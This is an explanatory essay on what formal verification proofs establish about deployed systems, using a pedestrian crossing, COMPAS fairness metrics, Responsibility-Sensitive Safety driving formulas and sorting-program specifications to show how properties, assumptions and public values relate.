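# What formal verification can tell regulators and the public about deployed technology

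## What a formal proof about a system says

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system behaves in a stated way in every case covered by a precise description of the system. Engineers have done this since the 1960s, at first by hand and on small programs. Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis, who won computing's Turing Award for automating much of the work, recall in their award lecture, *Model Checking* (2009), that proofs for large programs were too hard to construct. Software now does most of the searching and checking, and engineers apply the method to processor circuits, communication protocols, aircraft control programs and the cores of operating systems. A company with such a proof may advertise its product as "formally verified" or "proved secure", and non-specialists then have to work out what that means.

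A *specification* states, in a language with exact meaning, what a system must or must not do, and each condition in it is a *property*. The proof is about a *model*, a mathematical description of the system and its surroundings. It also relies on *assumptions*, which are taken as true without proof, such as that the hardware works. The *proof* is a chain of logical steps from the model and the assumptions to the property. This chain can be very long, so a program called a *proof checker* checks every step.

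### A crossing with two lights

A pedestrian crossing is small enough to work through completely on paper. One light faces the cars and another faces the pedestrians. Each shows only red or green, so there are four combinations.

| Car light | Walker light | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| red | red | everyone waits |
| green | red | cars go |
| red | green | walkers go |
| green | green | both go, and someone may get hurt |

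The property is that the car light and the walker light are never both green. Engineers would write it in *temporal logic*, a formal language for statements about what holds always, eventually or within a time limit. The formula is G ¬(C ∧ W), where G means "always", ¬ means "not", C means "the car light is green", ∧ means "and", and W means "the walker light is green".

The model is the set of rules that the controller follows. The controller starts with both lights red and may then turn exactly one of them green. While a light is green, the controller may only turn that light red again.

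The property can be proved by starting from both red and following every rule. One step leads to "cars green" or "walkers green", and the only step from either leads back to both red. The system can therefore reach only these three states, and "both green" is not one of them. The proof holds for any length of operation and any order of turns, because every possible run moves only among those three states.

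A shorter proof, which needs no list of states, shows that the starting state is fine and that no permitted step leads from a fine state to a bad one. Logicians call this an invariance argument, and it works on systems with far too many states to write down.

A tester would instead watch the crossing for a day, or run its software through a lot of simulated traffic, and report that the two greens never came on together. Testing covers only some of the possible runs, as Cousot explains in *Abstract Interpretation in a Nutshell*, and may miss the bad one. This hardly matters with three reachable states, but the number of combinations multiplies with every part engineers add. Twenty linked crossings with four combinations each have 4²⁰ between them, more than a trillion.

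Tests rest on assumptions, just as proofs do. Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *BP*, consider fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it breaks. A clean result is also a guarantee if we assume that the program in use never reaches a state the fuzzing missed, but that assumption is almost certainly false for any program of real size. However, a roadside test runs on the actual lamps and wires, which the three-state proof does not include.

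### Red for ever

The same property can be proved even faster for a controller that does nothing. Both lights start red and stay red, so nobody ever gets to cross the road. The proof still succeeds because the controller has only one reachable state, and that state isn't "both green".

"Never both green" is a *safety property*, meaning that something bad never happens. The software newsletter Computer Things points out that a system that does nothing will satisfy properties of this kind. Ruling out such a system requires a *liveness property*, meaning that something good eventually happens. For the crossing, this is "the walker light always turns green again eventually", or G F W, with F for "eventually", and the same for the cars. Brown University's *CS1950Y Lecture 17* (2018) adds the same kind of property for a junction with two traffic lights, after showing that the dangerous states can't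 be reached.

The do-nothing controller fails the new property. Less obviously, so does the original one. Its rules let it turn either light green from both red, so it may pick the cars every single time: cars green, both red, cars green, and so on without end. The fix is to make the controller remember whose turn it is, which gives a cycle of four stages:

1. both red, cars next
2. cars green
3. both red, walkers next
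4. walkers green, then back to the start

We can prove that pedestrians will eventually get a green light by counting the stages left before it comes, such as three, two, one, zero. The count is a whole number that falls with each stage and can't go below zero, so it must eventually reach zero. This argument also assumes that each stage eventually ends.

The specification sets no time limit, however. A controller satisfies both properties whether it keeps the cars on green for an hour or a week. This is because the formal definitions in Alpern and Schneider (1985), *Defining Liveness*, treat a run as an infinite sequence of states.

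- For a safety property, any run that breaks it has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair.
- For a liveness property, every finite beginning has some continuation that satisfies it.

An hour at red is only the finite beginning of a run, so it doesn't violate a requirement that the light eventually turn green. The light might still change in the next minute. Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property combines a safety property and a liveness property, so it's always fair to ask what a specification's liveness part is. If it has none, some version of the do-nothing controller probably passes.

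Pedestrians want a specific limit, which someone has to choose, such as "walkers never wait more than 90 seconds". A promise with a deadline behaves much more like a safety property, as Henzinger observed in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later* (1992), because once the 90 seconds have passed, a later green light can't undo the violation. The do-nothing controller violates this promise in its second minute. Proving that a controller keeps it requires a more detailed model, with a clock and a limit on how long each stage lasts.

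### Three ways to get a proof

Following every rule from the starting state, as above, is a small example of *model checking*, which Clarke and Emerson in the United States and Sifakis in France developed independently in the early 1980s. The user supplies a finite model and a property in temporal logic, and a program searches the model's states exhaustively. If the property fails, most such programs print a counterexample, which is a run that ends in the failure or loops forever without the required event, such as "cars green, both red, cars green" repeated endlessly. Clarke and colleagues report that some engineers use model checking for this feature alone. The obstacle is the number of states. Listing them one at a time can be adequate up to about a million, but beyond that the tools need a compact way to represent huge sets of states, or a simplified model. Some tools search only a fixed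 number of steps from the start. This *bounded* model checking is good at finding bugs, but Cousot doesn't count it as proof, since an error may occur after the last step searched. The claim that a product "passed model checking" is therefore hard to assess without knowing which kind was used.

In *theorem proving* a person builds the argument, usually with a program called a proof assistant that accepts a step only if it follows by the rules of logic. Nobody has to list the system's states, so the method also works for systems with infinitely many. For example, a single proof could cover the turn-taking rule for a junction with any number of lights. The work requires skilled labour. The best-known case is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that keeps programs apart. Its developers used the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL to prove that the kernel's C code follows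 its specification, and on some processor types they extended the proof to the binary code that the chip runs. Isabelle itself could contain errors, but its designers kept the part that has to be right as small as they could, and a separate small checker can check the result. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* advises readers who are worried about the proof to worry about the assumptions instead, because those are far more likely to cause problems, and that seems right as a general rule.

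*Abstract interpretation* replaces a program's exact behaviour, which is usually too complicated to compute, with a simpler and larger set of behaviours that certainly includes it. If no behaviour in the larger set reaches a forbidden state, neither does the program. Suppose an analyser tracks the crossing's two lights separately. It finds that each light can be red or green, but not which combinations can occur, so its larger set includes "both green" and it raises a false alarm. Tracking the lights as a pair removes the alarm. Cousot shows that no automatic method can eliminate false alarms for every program. However, a sound analyser, meaning one whose larger set includes everything the program can do, never misses a real error of the kind it looks for. Aircraft makers have used one called Astrée to prove that control programs written in C are free of run-time errors, such as writing past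 the end of a block of memory. This is a narrower claim than the one for seL4, since a program can be free of run-time errors and still do the wrong thing.

### From the public value to the device

It matters that two traffic signals are never both green because people want to cross the road safely. There are several steps between that property and a safe crossing.

*The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) defines a requirement as a condition on the world outside the machine, and a specification as a description that gives the builder everything needed to build the machine without further knowledge of that world. For the crossing, the requirement might be that cars and pedestrians are never on the stripes at the same time. The controller can't ensure this directly, because it controls only the lights. Facts about the street connect the lights to the requirement: drivers stop at red,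 pedestrians wait for green, and anyone who has started crossing reaches the far kerb before the cars get a green light.

A valid proof that a traffic-light controller meets its specification doesn't establish that pedestrians can cross safely. Nothing in its four-stage cycle stops the controller from turning the walker light red and the car light green one second later, while an old man is still halfway across. *What are requirements?* (Easterbrook, 2004) describes a similar case, a door that opens to a password. The software keeps strangers out of an office, where people remember their passwords and keep them private. The same correct software protects nobody in a care home where residents can't remember their passwords and share them with one another.

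This is the difference between *verification*, which checks the system against its specification, and *validation*, which checks whether the specification describes what people wanted. Easterbrook calls checking a program against an exact specification entirely objective, provided one knows the program and its computer well enough. Validation has to settle whether anyone overlooked a requirement, such as a liveness property, or a fact about the world, so someone has to go and look at the street. Software helps a little. Clarke and colleagues note that a program can check whether some model satisfies all the requirements at once, but that there is no agreement on what would make a set of requirements complete, and that formal requirements are dense and not always easy to understand.

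For the crossing the whole chain looks like this:

| Link | At the crossing | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Public value to requirement | "People on foot get across unhurt and without long delays" becomes "no car and walker on the stripes together" and a longest acceptable wait | Human judgement |
| Requirement to specification | These become "never both green" and "green within 90 seconds" | Human judgement about drivers and walkers, plus a proof if someone writes the facts down formally |
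| Specification to model | The controller's rules satisfy the properties | Proof |
| Model to program | The code in the control box follows the rules | Proof in some projects, review and testing in the rest |
| Program to device in use | Processor, wires and lamps do what the code commands, on this street, in this weather | Human judgement, backed by inspection and measurement |

The link from model to program is where projects differ most. The seL4 developers proved it. A team that verifies only a design, and then has programmers write the code from it, has not, and both may call their product formally verified. (Where the proved parts of a product stop is its *verification boundary*.)

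No project proves that its model matches the device, because a proof by definition applies to the model. Murray and van Oorschot illustrate this with row-hammer attacks, in which an attacker changes the contents of a memory cell without writing to it. Models of computers normally assume that only a write can change a cell. After such an attack on a verified system, the theorem is still true, but the system may be broken. At the crossing, rainwater in a junction box could likewise light both greens.

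### Deciding, trusting and keeping watch

A regulator has to approve the crossing, refuse it, or attach conditions. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (2011) explains that safety certification is meant to assure society that a system poses no unacceptable risk of harm, and that it rests on scrutiny of an argument that evidence justifies the safety claims. A proof is one piece of such evidence, and its main use is to narrow the search for problems. Klein, one of the seL4 verifiers, told an audience of non-specialists in 2009 that the proof removed 7,500 lines of C from consideration and left the assumptions as the place to look for attacks. If the proof for the crossing covers the code itself, the regulator can skip the code and examine the wiring, the walking speeds and the 90 seconds.

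Someone who lives beside the crossing doesn't have to approve it, but she needs grounds for trusting it or objecting to it, and the word "proved" alone gives her neither. Many non-experts take "proved secure" to mean secure against every possible attack, according to Murray and van Oorschot, and "proved safe" can be misread in the same way. It would help her more to know which properties the engineers proved, what they left out and who made those choices. Then she can argue that 90 seconds is too long in the rain, or that her father needs more time to get across. Both complaints concern links in the chain that rest on judgement, so the proof can't settle them. She will mostly have to rely on other people anyway. Passengers trust aircraft because of the technologies, norms, laws and institutions around airline safety, as *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) observes, and very few of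 them have read any of the evidence.

During development, engineers have a model of the crossing and can reason about all of its runs, including the infinite ones. Once the crossing is in use, observers have a single crossing and limited time to watch it. A finite observation can always expose a broken safety property but never a broken liveness property. *Quantitative Safety and Liveness* (Henzinger, Mazzocchi and Saraç, 2023) starts from this contrast. A monitoring device, or a passer-by with a phone, can therefore catch both lights on green. If the proof was sound, the fault must lie in an assumption or in a link that nobody proved, so investigators know where to look.

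*A liveness example in TLA+* (Surfing Complexity, 2024) introduces liveness with someone stuck at a long red light who can't tell whether it is slow or broken. A snapshot of the light can't settle the question. If the specification requires only that the light "eventually" change, waiting longer won't settle it either. If it requires a change within 90 seconds, the person can time it.

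## Choosing a property to stand for a public value

"Never both green" is an easy property to agree on, because nobody wants cars and pedestrians on the stripes together. Fairness and careful driving are harder, since people disagree about what they require. A specification for a court's risk score nevertheless has to express fairness in percentages, and one for a driverless car has to express care in metres. Whoever writes the formula decides questions of ethics and politics along the way, and a later proof can't show whether those decisions were good ones. (The same is true of differential privacy, a formula that stands for privacy, and of robustness, which often stands for the reliability of a neural network.)

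### Fairness as a percentage

American courts use a commercial tool called COMPAS when deciding on bail, sentencing and parole. It scores a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica analysed scores from Broward County, Florida, and called the tool biased against black defendants. Northpointe, the company behind it, denied this, and each side had a measure of fairness that supported its position.

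*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) gives exact definitions. Suppose a tool labels everyone high risk or low risk, and we later learn who reoffended.

- The *base rate*, p, is the share of a group who reoffend.
- The *positive predictive value* (PPV), or precision, is the share of people with a high-risk label who reoffend.
- The *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of people who don't reoffend but have a high-risk label.
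- The *false negative rate* (FNR) is the share of people who do reoffend but have a low-risk label.

The PPV is a share of everyone with the label, while the FPR is a share of everyone who does not reoffend, with or without the label. A tool has *predictive parity* if its PPV is the same for both groups, and *error rate balance* if its FPR and FNR are each the same for both groups. *Calibration* resembles predictive parity but applies to each score separately, so black and white defendants with a score of 7, for example, must reoffend at the same rate.

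Northpointe relied on predictive parity and ProPublica on error rates. *Fairness in machine learning* (Long, 2020) gives the counts. Among defendants whom the police did not arrest again, 805 of 1,795 black defendants (44.9%) and 349 of 1,488 white defendants (23.5%) had a high-risk label. The false negative rate was lower for black defendants (28.0%) than for white defendants (47.7%). But together with the sizes of the two groups, these figures imply that a high-risk label was right about 63% of the time for black defendants and 59% for white defendants, which is close to predictive parity.

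The two findings are connected. In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the tool correctly labels a share (1 − FNR) of them. A PPV of 80% means one false alarm for every four correct labels, and in general there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false alarms for each correct one. Multiplying these together gives the number of false alarms. Dividing by the (1 − p)N people who don't reoffend gives Chouldechova's equation:

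FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here it is for two groups of 1,000, with a PPV of 80% and an FNR of 20% in both.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 25% |
| People who reoffend | 500 | 250 |
| Of these, high-risk label | 400 | 200 |
| People who don't reoffend | 500 | 750 |
| Of these, high-risk label | 100 | 50 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 6.7% |

Someone in group A who won't reoffend is three times as likely to get a high-risk label as someone in group B who won't reoffend. This difference comes entirely from the factor p/(1 − p), which is 1 in group A and 1/3 in group B. The tool could have a false positive rate of 20% in both groups if it wrongly labelled 150 people in group B instead of 50. But its PPV for group B would then fall to 200 out of 350, or 57%, and a judge would have good reason to take the label less seriously for that group.

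All these percentages depend on the population as well as the tool, whereas "never both green" describes the controller alone. A proof that a tool has equal error rates therefore needs an assumption about who will come before the court. If another county with different base rates buys the same tool, the proof does not apply there.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Chouldechova's result follows from the equation. If two groups have different base rates but the same PPV, they can't also have both the same FPR and the same FNR. The exception is a PPV of 100%, which makes the FPR zero in both groups, as with perfect prediction.

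*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved a similar theorem for scores that express probabilities. Unless prediction is perfect or the two groups have equal base rates, no scoring method can meet three conditions at once: calibration within each group, equal average scores across groups for people who reoffend, and equal average scores across groups for people who don't.

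Simple algebra shows why. Let x be the average score of people who reoffend and y the average score of people who don't. Calibration makes a group's overall average score equal to its base rate p, so p = px + (1 − p)y, or p(1 − x) = (1 − p)y. If x and y are the same for both groups, this equation allows only one value of p, so the base rates must be equal unless prediction is perfect (x = 1 and y = 0).

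The argument applies however the scores are produced, including by human judges, but it requires a yes-or-no outcome. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) finds that the incompatibility need not hold for predictions of a quantity. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) extends the impossibility results from particular combinations of criteria to finite checklists in general.

A regulator can therefore set fairness requirements that contradict each other. If a tender for a risk tool requires both predictive parity and error rate balance, and the groups have different base rates, no supplier can realistically meet both requirements.

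### Replies to the theorems

One reply is that fairness never required exact equality. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, argue that a difference of 2, 5 or even 10 percentage points between groups may be acceptable, depending on the use. With a small tolerance, they found many models that kept positive predictive value, false positive rates and false negative rates all nearly equal across groups, even when base rates differed moderately. They confirmed this on five real datasets. Meeting all three criteria can be easier when the tool may select only a few people, as when a lender has few loans to offer.

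Suppose the tool labels only 150 people high risk in group A, of whom 120 reoffend, and 75 in group B, of whom 60 reoffend. Both groups then have a PPV of 80% and an FNR of 76%. The false positive rates are 6% and 2%, a difference of 4 points, which is within a tolerance of 5 points. However, people who don't reoffend are still three times as likely to be labeled high risk in group A as in group B, and the tool misses about three-quarters of the people who do reoffend. Anyone who accepts a tolerance should therefore ask to see the rates and their ratio as well as the difference.

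Other replies change the problem. Reich and Vijaykumar (2020), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, require the scores to be calibrated but require equal error rates only for the yes-or-no decisions based on them. Both requirements can be met under certain conditions. If base rates differ, Chouldechova's equation implies that those decisions can't also have predictive parity. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) treats base rates as depending partly on the decision rule, since people may behave differently when they know how a court will treat them. It shows that equal error rates and predictive parity can then hold together.

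Philosophers have questioned whether all the criteria are relevant to fairness. Long argues that equal false positive rates are not. When base rates differ, a calibrated tool can produce equal false positive rates only if the court applies different thresholds for different groups, so that one defendant stays in jail while another, equally likely to be arrested again, goes home. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, estimated how far apart the thresholds would be in Broward County. If the court would otherwise detain everyone with at least a 25% risk of violent reoffending, the best way to equalise false positive rates is to set the threshold at 17% for one race and 31% for the other.

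Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, reaches a similar conclusion with coins. Each person gets a random coin, labelled with its chance of landing heads, and goes to one of two rooms, also at random. An algorithm predicts heads if the number on the label is above 0.5. In the first room, 12 people have coins marked 0.75 and 8 have coins marked 0.125. In the second, 10 have coins marked 0.6 and 10 have coins marked 0.4. If the coins land exactly as often as their labels predict, 10 people in each room get heads, so the base rates are equal. Yet the false positive rate is 30% in the first room and 40% in the second, and the false negative rate is 10% in the first and 40% in the second. Nobody has treated anyone unfairly because of their room, but the algorithm fails all but one of the eleven criteria that Hedden examines, the exception being calibration.

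This is a good argument that equal error rates aren't necessary for fairness in every case, but its implications for courts are less clear. Hedden grants that rooms have no history of oppression and do not affect how the coins land, whereas race affects both how people live and how others treat them. *People are not coins* (2022) responds that morally different kinds of prediction need different constraints. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* describes other philosophers who defend error rates as evidence of whether an institution cares equally about the people it judges.

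*Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) argues that calibration doesn't make a score "mean the same thing" for everyone, which is the usual reason given for requiring it. Every defendant belongs to many groups, such as those based on age, town or sex. Scores that are calibrated for black and white defendants won't be calibrated for every other grouping unless the tool is perfect. *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* (2022) concludes that violating calibration is unfair in some contexts but not in others.

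All these measures depend on an earlier choice about what counts as reoffending. The data record arrests, and Corbett-Davies and Goel cite evidence that American police are more likely to arrest black people than white people for the same drug offences. Arrests for violent crime seem to be a more even-handed measure. Counting only violent-crime arrests lowers the Broward County base rates from 51% and 39% to 21% and 12%. Someone who reads "equal false positive rates" in a specification should first check how it defines a positive.

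### Careful driving in metres

The law of negligence requires drivers to take "reasonable care" without defining it. Courts decide what that means case by case, usually after an accident, and their answers change with social norms. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) expresses one interpretation of this duty as formulas. The three worked at Mobileye, which develops driving technology, and called their model *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS). It starts from five common-sense rules, including not to hit someone from behind.

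For that rule they define a safe following distance by imagining a bad moment. The car in front brakes hard. The car behind takes some time to respond, and may even be accelerating during that time, before it brakes until it stops. The safe distance is the smallest gap at which the cars still don't touch:

d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)²/(2b₁) − v₂²/(2b₂)

Here v₁ and v₂ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, a is the most the rear car may accelerate during that time, b₁ is the least it will then brake, and b₂ is the most the front car will brake. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers while responding. The third is its braking distance, and the fourth is the front car's braking distance. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

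In one example, two cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The rear car takes 1 s to respond, accelerates at 2 m/s² during that time and then brakes at 4 m/s², while the front car brakes at 8 m/s². The required distance between them is 20 + 1 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 m. If the rear car can be relied on to brake at 6 m/s², the third term falls to 40.3 m and the distance to 36.3 m.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues require a car to make a proper response when the gap to the car in front becomes shorter than this distance. The car has the response time ρ and must then brake by at least b₁ until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The rule doesn't require the car to keep the distance at all times, which would be impossible when another car cuts in. They prove that a car that follows the rule never hits the one in front, provided the front car never reverses and never brakes harder than b₂.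 The proof is much like the invariance argument for the crossing. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verifies the rule, along with a version for cars that meet head-on, where both have to brake.

The values in this example are illustrative. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues leave them open in their 2017 paper and argue that regulators should set them, since they determine what a driver may assume about everyone else on the road. With cars 5 m long, a lane carries about 1,170 cars an hour if everyone keeps 56.5 m apart, and about 1,740 if the gaps are 36.3 m. But if the regulator sets the following car's minimum braking at 6 m/s² and a wet road allows only 4, a car following at exactly 36.3 m will hit the stationary car in front at about 46 km/h. Assuming that the front car might stop instantly would require a gap of 81.5 m, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn that such extreme caution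 would prevent a normal flow of traffic.

After an accident, a judge applying "reasonable care" can take account of the rain, the worn tyres and the school nearby. The RSS formula needs its numbers beforehand. Regulators can set different values for wet or icy roads, but they must anticipate the conditions, and the car must recognise them. In return, everyone knows the standard before an accident, and engineers can prove that a design meets it. RSS is best understood as one proposal for what careful driving means, and a court could still find that a car that satisfied it was driving carelessly.

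### Who should choose

Engineers and statisticians can measure how hard a car brakes on a wet road, or how a lower false positive rate for one group affects another. This gives them no special authority to decide how much traffic to sacrifice for safety, or who should bear the remaining risk. In *Society-in-the-Loop*, Rahwan (2017) says that when an algorithm has wide effects, society has to settle the trade-offs between values and decide who gets the benefits and who bears the harms. He compares this to setting speed limits. A limit of zero would end road accidents, but regulators settle on a higher one after long experience of what the public will accept. Rahwan says this is hard to repeat for algorithms because lawyers and ethicists often can't state their expectations in a form that engineers can use, and engineers often can't describe a system's behaviour in a form that lawyers and ethicists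 can judge.

Legislators have the authority, but the laws they have written rarely contain a suitable formula. American law on *disparate impact*, for example, prohibits employment practices that disadvantage a protected group without justification. In 1955 the Duke Power Company began to require a high school diploma for promotion, which excluded most of its black employees. The Supreme Court ruled in 1971 that this was illegal because the diploma had little to do with the job. The same disparity would have been legal if the job had needed the diploma, as Corbett-Davies and Goel point out, so no percentage can express the legal test. A legislature that wants a provable property therefore has to decide which disparities are justified, a question that existing law leaves to judges.

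The people a system affects could also help choose the property directly. *I think this is fair* (2025) describes a study in which 26 people without AI expertise assessed a credit rating system. They chose which characteristics to protect, how to measure fairness for each one, and how much unfairness to tolerate. They didn't settle on one measure for everything, and their limits were strict but varied from person to person. So consultation alone is unlikely to produce a single formula, and someone still has to combine the answers.

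The range of measures people can choose from also matters. *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (2026) reports that experts rely on measures for whole groups, because these are statistically feasible, while affected people care more about how individuals are treated. Most consultations only let people choose among measures that experts have defined. A defendant who objects that nobody looked at her particular case can't express that objection by choosing between PPV and FPR.

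Salehi Fathabadi (2026), in *Formal Verification for Human-Centred Trust in AI*, wants to extend participation to the specification itself. In this proposal, called *Participatory Verification*, workshops would draw out people's values, specialists would turn them into formal constraints, the participants would check the translation, and the results would come back in terms they could understand. The aim is to avoid "certification theatre", in which a system meets its formal requirements without addressing anyone's concerns. The paper is a vision, with no trial behind it, and one of its own formulas shows how much work remains:

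G (pedestrian_present → Priority(pedestrian_safety, traffic_efficiency))

This means that whenever a pedestrian is present, safety has priority over efficiency. Everything that people would argue about in a workshop depends on how "Priority" is defined. It could mean that cars wait five seconds for someone near the kerb, or all afternoon. Until somebody defines it, the formula is an ordinary sentence in mathematical notation, and there is nothing to prove.

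A reasonable division of the work would have engineers supply the facts and the consequences of each option, an accountable public body choose the numbers, and affected people have a say before the choice and again once they've seen its results. Letting a supplier pick the property, prove it and advertise the proof seems hardest to defend.

### Putting priorities in the open

Values also conflict, and a list of properties doesn't determine what a system should do when it can't satisfy them all. In *Formal Raising*, Drechsler and Plump (2026) propose building checkable ethical properties into an AI system's development from the start and making their order of priority part of the specification. Their illustrative list gives protection of life a priority of 100, avoiding serious harm 90, autonomy 70, non-manipulation 60, truthfulness 50, privacy 40 and keeping commitments 30. Non-discrimination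 is a hard rule with no priority number.

To choose between two actions, the program first checks the hard rules and prefers an action that breaks none to one that breaks any. If that doesn't settle the choice, it goes down the priorities to the first level where the actions differ in violations and picks the one with fewer. The priority numbers only give an order, so 100 isn't twice as important as 50. If the actions don't differ at any level, the program reports that the specification doesn't rank one above the other, and a person can step in.

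Drechsler and Plump wrote a small demonstrator in the programming language C and worked through five examples. In one, an attacker asks where somebody is. Telling the truth would endanger a life, so the program chooses to lie, but it still records the lie as a violation of truthfulness. This choice follows from the order of two separate properties, so nobody had to write a rule permitting lies that save a life. In another example, the program discloses confidential information to prevent serious harm, for the same reason. The demonstrator shows that a program can resolve such conflicts in a way that others can trace and dispute. It is weak evidence of how a real AI system would behave, because the description of each action, including whether it deceives or endangers anyone, has to come from outside the program. Drechsler and Plump acknowledge that a formally correct decision can be wrong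 if that description is wrong.

Because the list is explicit, a reader can check it for problems. The list makes non-discrimination a hard rule but not protection of life. Under the published procedure, if one action discriminates but saves a life and another does neither, the program picks the second and the person dies. In the paper's example, the alternative to discriminating is only a minor inconvenience, so the hard rule looks obviously right. Violations are also yes or no, so leaking a single medical record counts the same as leaking a million. Drechsler and Plump acknowledge that a fixed order may be too rigid and don't present theirs as universal. Still, a reader can find these problems without knowing C or logic, which is an advantage over values hidden in training data.

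### Testing a property from both sides

The same kind of search works for any proposed property, and people can do it before anyone pays for a proof.

1. Write down the value in ordinary words, and say whom it should protect.
2. Look for a system that satisfies the property and violates the value. Lazy designs and hostile ones are good places to start.
3. Look for an acceptable system that fails the property.
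4. If step 2 finds something, the property isn't sufficient, so add others to it. If step 3 finds something, the property isn't necessary, so change it or use it as a warning sign instead of a condition of approval.
5. Repeat with the new version, and publish any cases that remain.

The do-nothing traffic controller is a find from step 2, and Hedden's coins are a find from step 3.

One possible property is that a risk tool ignores gender, so that two people who differ only in gender always get the same score. This is attractive for verification because it depends only on the program, not on assumptions about the population. But Corbett-Davies and Goel found that women in Broward County with a COMPAS score of 7 reoffended less than 50% of the time, and men with the same score more than 60%. A tool that ignores gender can therefore keep low-risk women in jail while it releases more dangerous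 men. Wisconsin uses separate tools for women and men to avoid this, and its Supreme Court has approved the practice, even though it violates the property.

Calibration fails at step 2. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that wants to refuse black applicants without appearing to. It scores everyone by neighbourhood alone and ignores income and credit history. Suppose that of 100 applicants in a mostly black neighbourhood, 50 have a 4% risk of default and 50 have a 36% risk. The bank gives all of them a score of 20%, and 20 of them default, so the scores are calibrated. If the bank lends only to people with scores below 10%, it refuses all 100, including the 50 who should have had a loan because their risk is 4%. Also requiring the bank to use all the relevant information would help, but that requirement is much harder to state formally.

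Equal false positive rates also fail at step 2. A designer can equalise them by making the predictions worse for one group. In the Broward County data, the rates became equal when the scores for black defendants were barely better than chance, which left some people in jail because of bad luck rather than high risk. The police can also change a group's rate by arresting more people. Suppose they arrest 500 more people from group A for trivial offences, and the court releases them all and none reoffend. Those 500 people now have arrest records, and the group's false positive rate halves from 100 out of 500 to 100 out of 1,000.

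For driving, a requirement to keep a safe distance at all times fails at step 3, because a careful driver breaks it whenever someone cuts in. The RSS rule about proper response fixes this problem. It still fails at step 2 because it places no duty on the car in front, so a car that repeatedly slams on its brakes for no reason satisfies the rule.

The test depends on people agreeing about the cases, and they won't always. Hedden used coins because it is hard to find a real prediction about people that everyone accepts as fair. Failing to find a bad case also proves nothing, since the search may have been too short or the searchers too alike. This is a strong reason to involve the people the system will affect. A man whose bank turned him down because of his address can describe the problem with calibration without knowing the term.

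## Writing the specification and testing whether reviewers understand it

After a public body chooses a property, someone has to write it in a formal language, and others have to read it and agree that it is what they wanted. A later proof can't correct a mistake in either step, because the proof starts from the formal text.

### Sorting a list

Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *claimcheck*, give a small example. The requirement is to sort a list of numbers. A programmer writes down what seems to be the point of sorting, which is that the output is in increasing order. If b is the output and b[i] is the number at position i, this becomes:

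for all positions i < j, b[i] ≤ b[j]

An ordinary sorting program satisfies this formula. So does a program that ignores its input and returns an empty list, since an empty list has no two numbers in the wrong order. A verifier, the program that does the proving, would accept both. If the second program were used to sort patients waiting for an operation by urgency, it would drop all of them from the list.

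The formula doesn't mention the input. An obvious repair is to require the output to contain the same values as the input. We can test this repair by trying more bad programs on a list with a repeated number, such as [3, 1, 3].

| What the program does | Output | In order? | Same values? | Same number of each? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns an empty list | [] | yes | no | no |
| Drops repeats | [1, 3] | yes | yes | no |
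| Repeats the wrong number | [1, 1, 3] | yes | yes | no |
| Returns the input unchanged | [3, 1, 3] | no | yes | yes |
| Sorts correctly | [1, 3, 3] | yes | yes | yes |

Two of the bad programs still pass the repaired specification, and one of them even returns a list of the right length. The specification should instead require every value to occur exactly as often in the output as in the input. With this condition and the one about order, only the correct program passes.

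A specification can also be too strong. An engineer who wants the output to be "increasing" might write b[i] < b[j] instead of b[i] ≤ b[j], but then no program could sort [3, 1, 3], because the two 3s are equal. Engineers will notice this mistake when the proof fails. They may then make the proof succeed by assuming that the input has no repeats, which gives a true theorem that doesn't cover lists like [3, 1, 3]. Readers should therefore check the assumptions as carefully as the conditions.

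(A program that runs for ever never returns a wrong list either. The specification therefore also needs a liveness property, that the program eventually finishes, although some verifiers check this by default.)

### Checks on a specification

Software can run the kind of test in the table before anyone writes the sorting program. The method in *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) starts from examples with known correct outputs. A specification should accept each correct output and reject versions that have been changed to make them wrong. Its score is the share of wrong outputs it rejects. On the four wrong outputs above, "in order" scores one out of four, and adding the count raises the score to four out of four.

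Researchers call these two properties soundness and completeness, but disagree on which is which. Lahiri calls a specification sound if it accepts everything correct and complete if it rejects everything incorrect. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) uses the words the other way round. Readers who see a specification described as "sound" should check which meaning the writer intended. The terms "too weak" and "too strong" are less ambiguous.

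Tests of this kind can find gaps that experts miss. Lahiri describes a specification that the language model GPT-4 wrote for a program that finds the common elements of two lists. It requires every item in the result to appear in both lists and no item to appear in the result twice. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", yet an empty result satisfies both conditions. The first condition should have been "an item is in the result if and only if it appears in both lists". Automatic tests on the whole collection found three specifications with wrong labels and two that were inconsistent because of copying errors.

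Examples can also reveal that the English was unclear. Suppose somebody asks for a program that removes duplicates from [1, 2, 3, 2, 4]. The answer could be [1, 2, 3, 4], with one copy of each number, or [1, 3, 4], without any number that occurred twice. Lahiri uses this case to show how a program can look right and still do something the user didn't want. The user can settle the question with a single example, without reading a formula.

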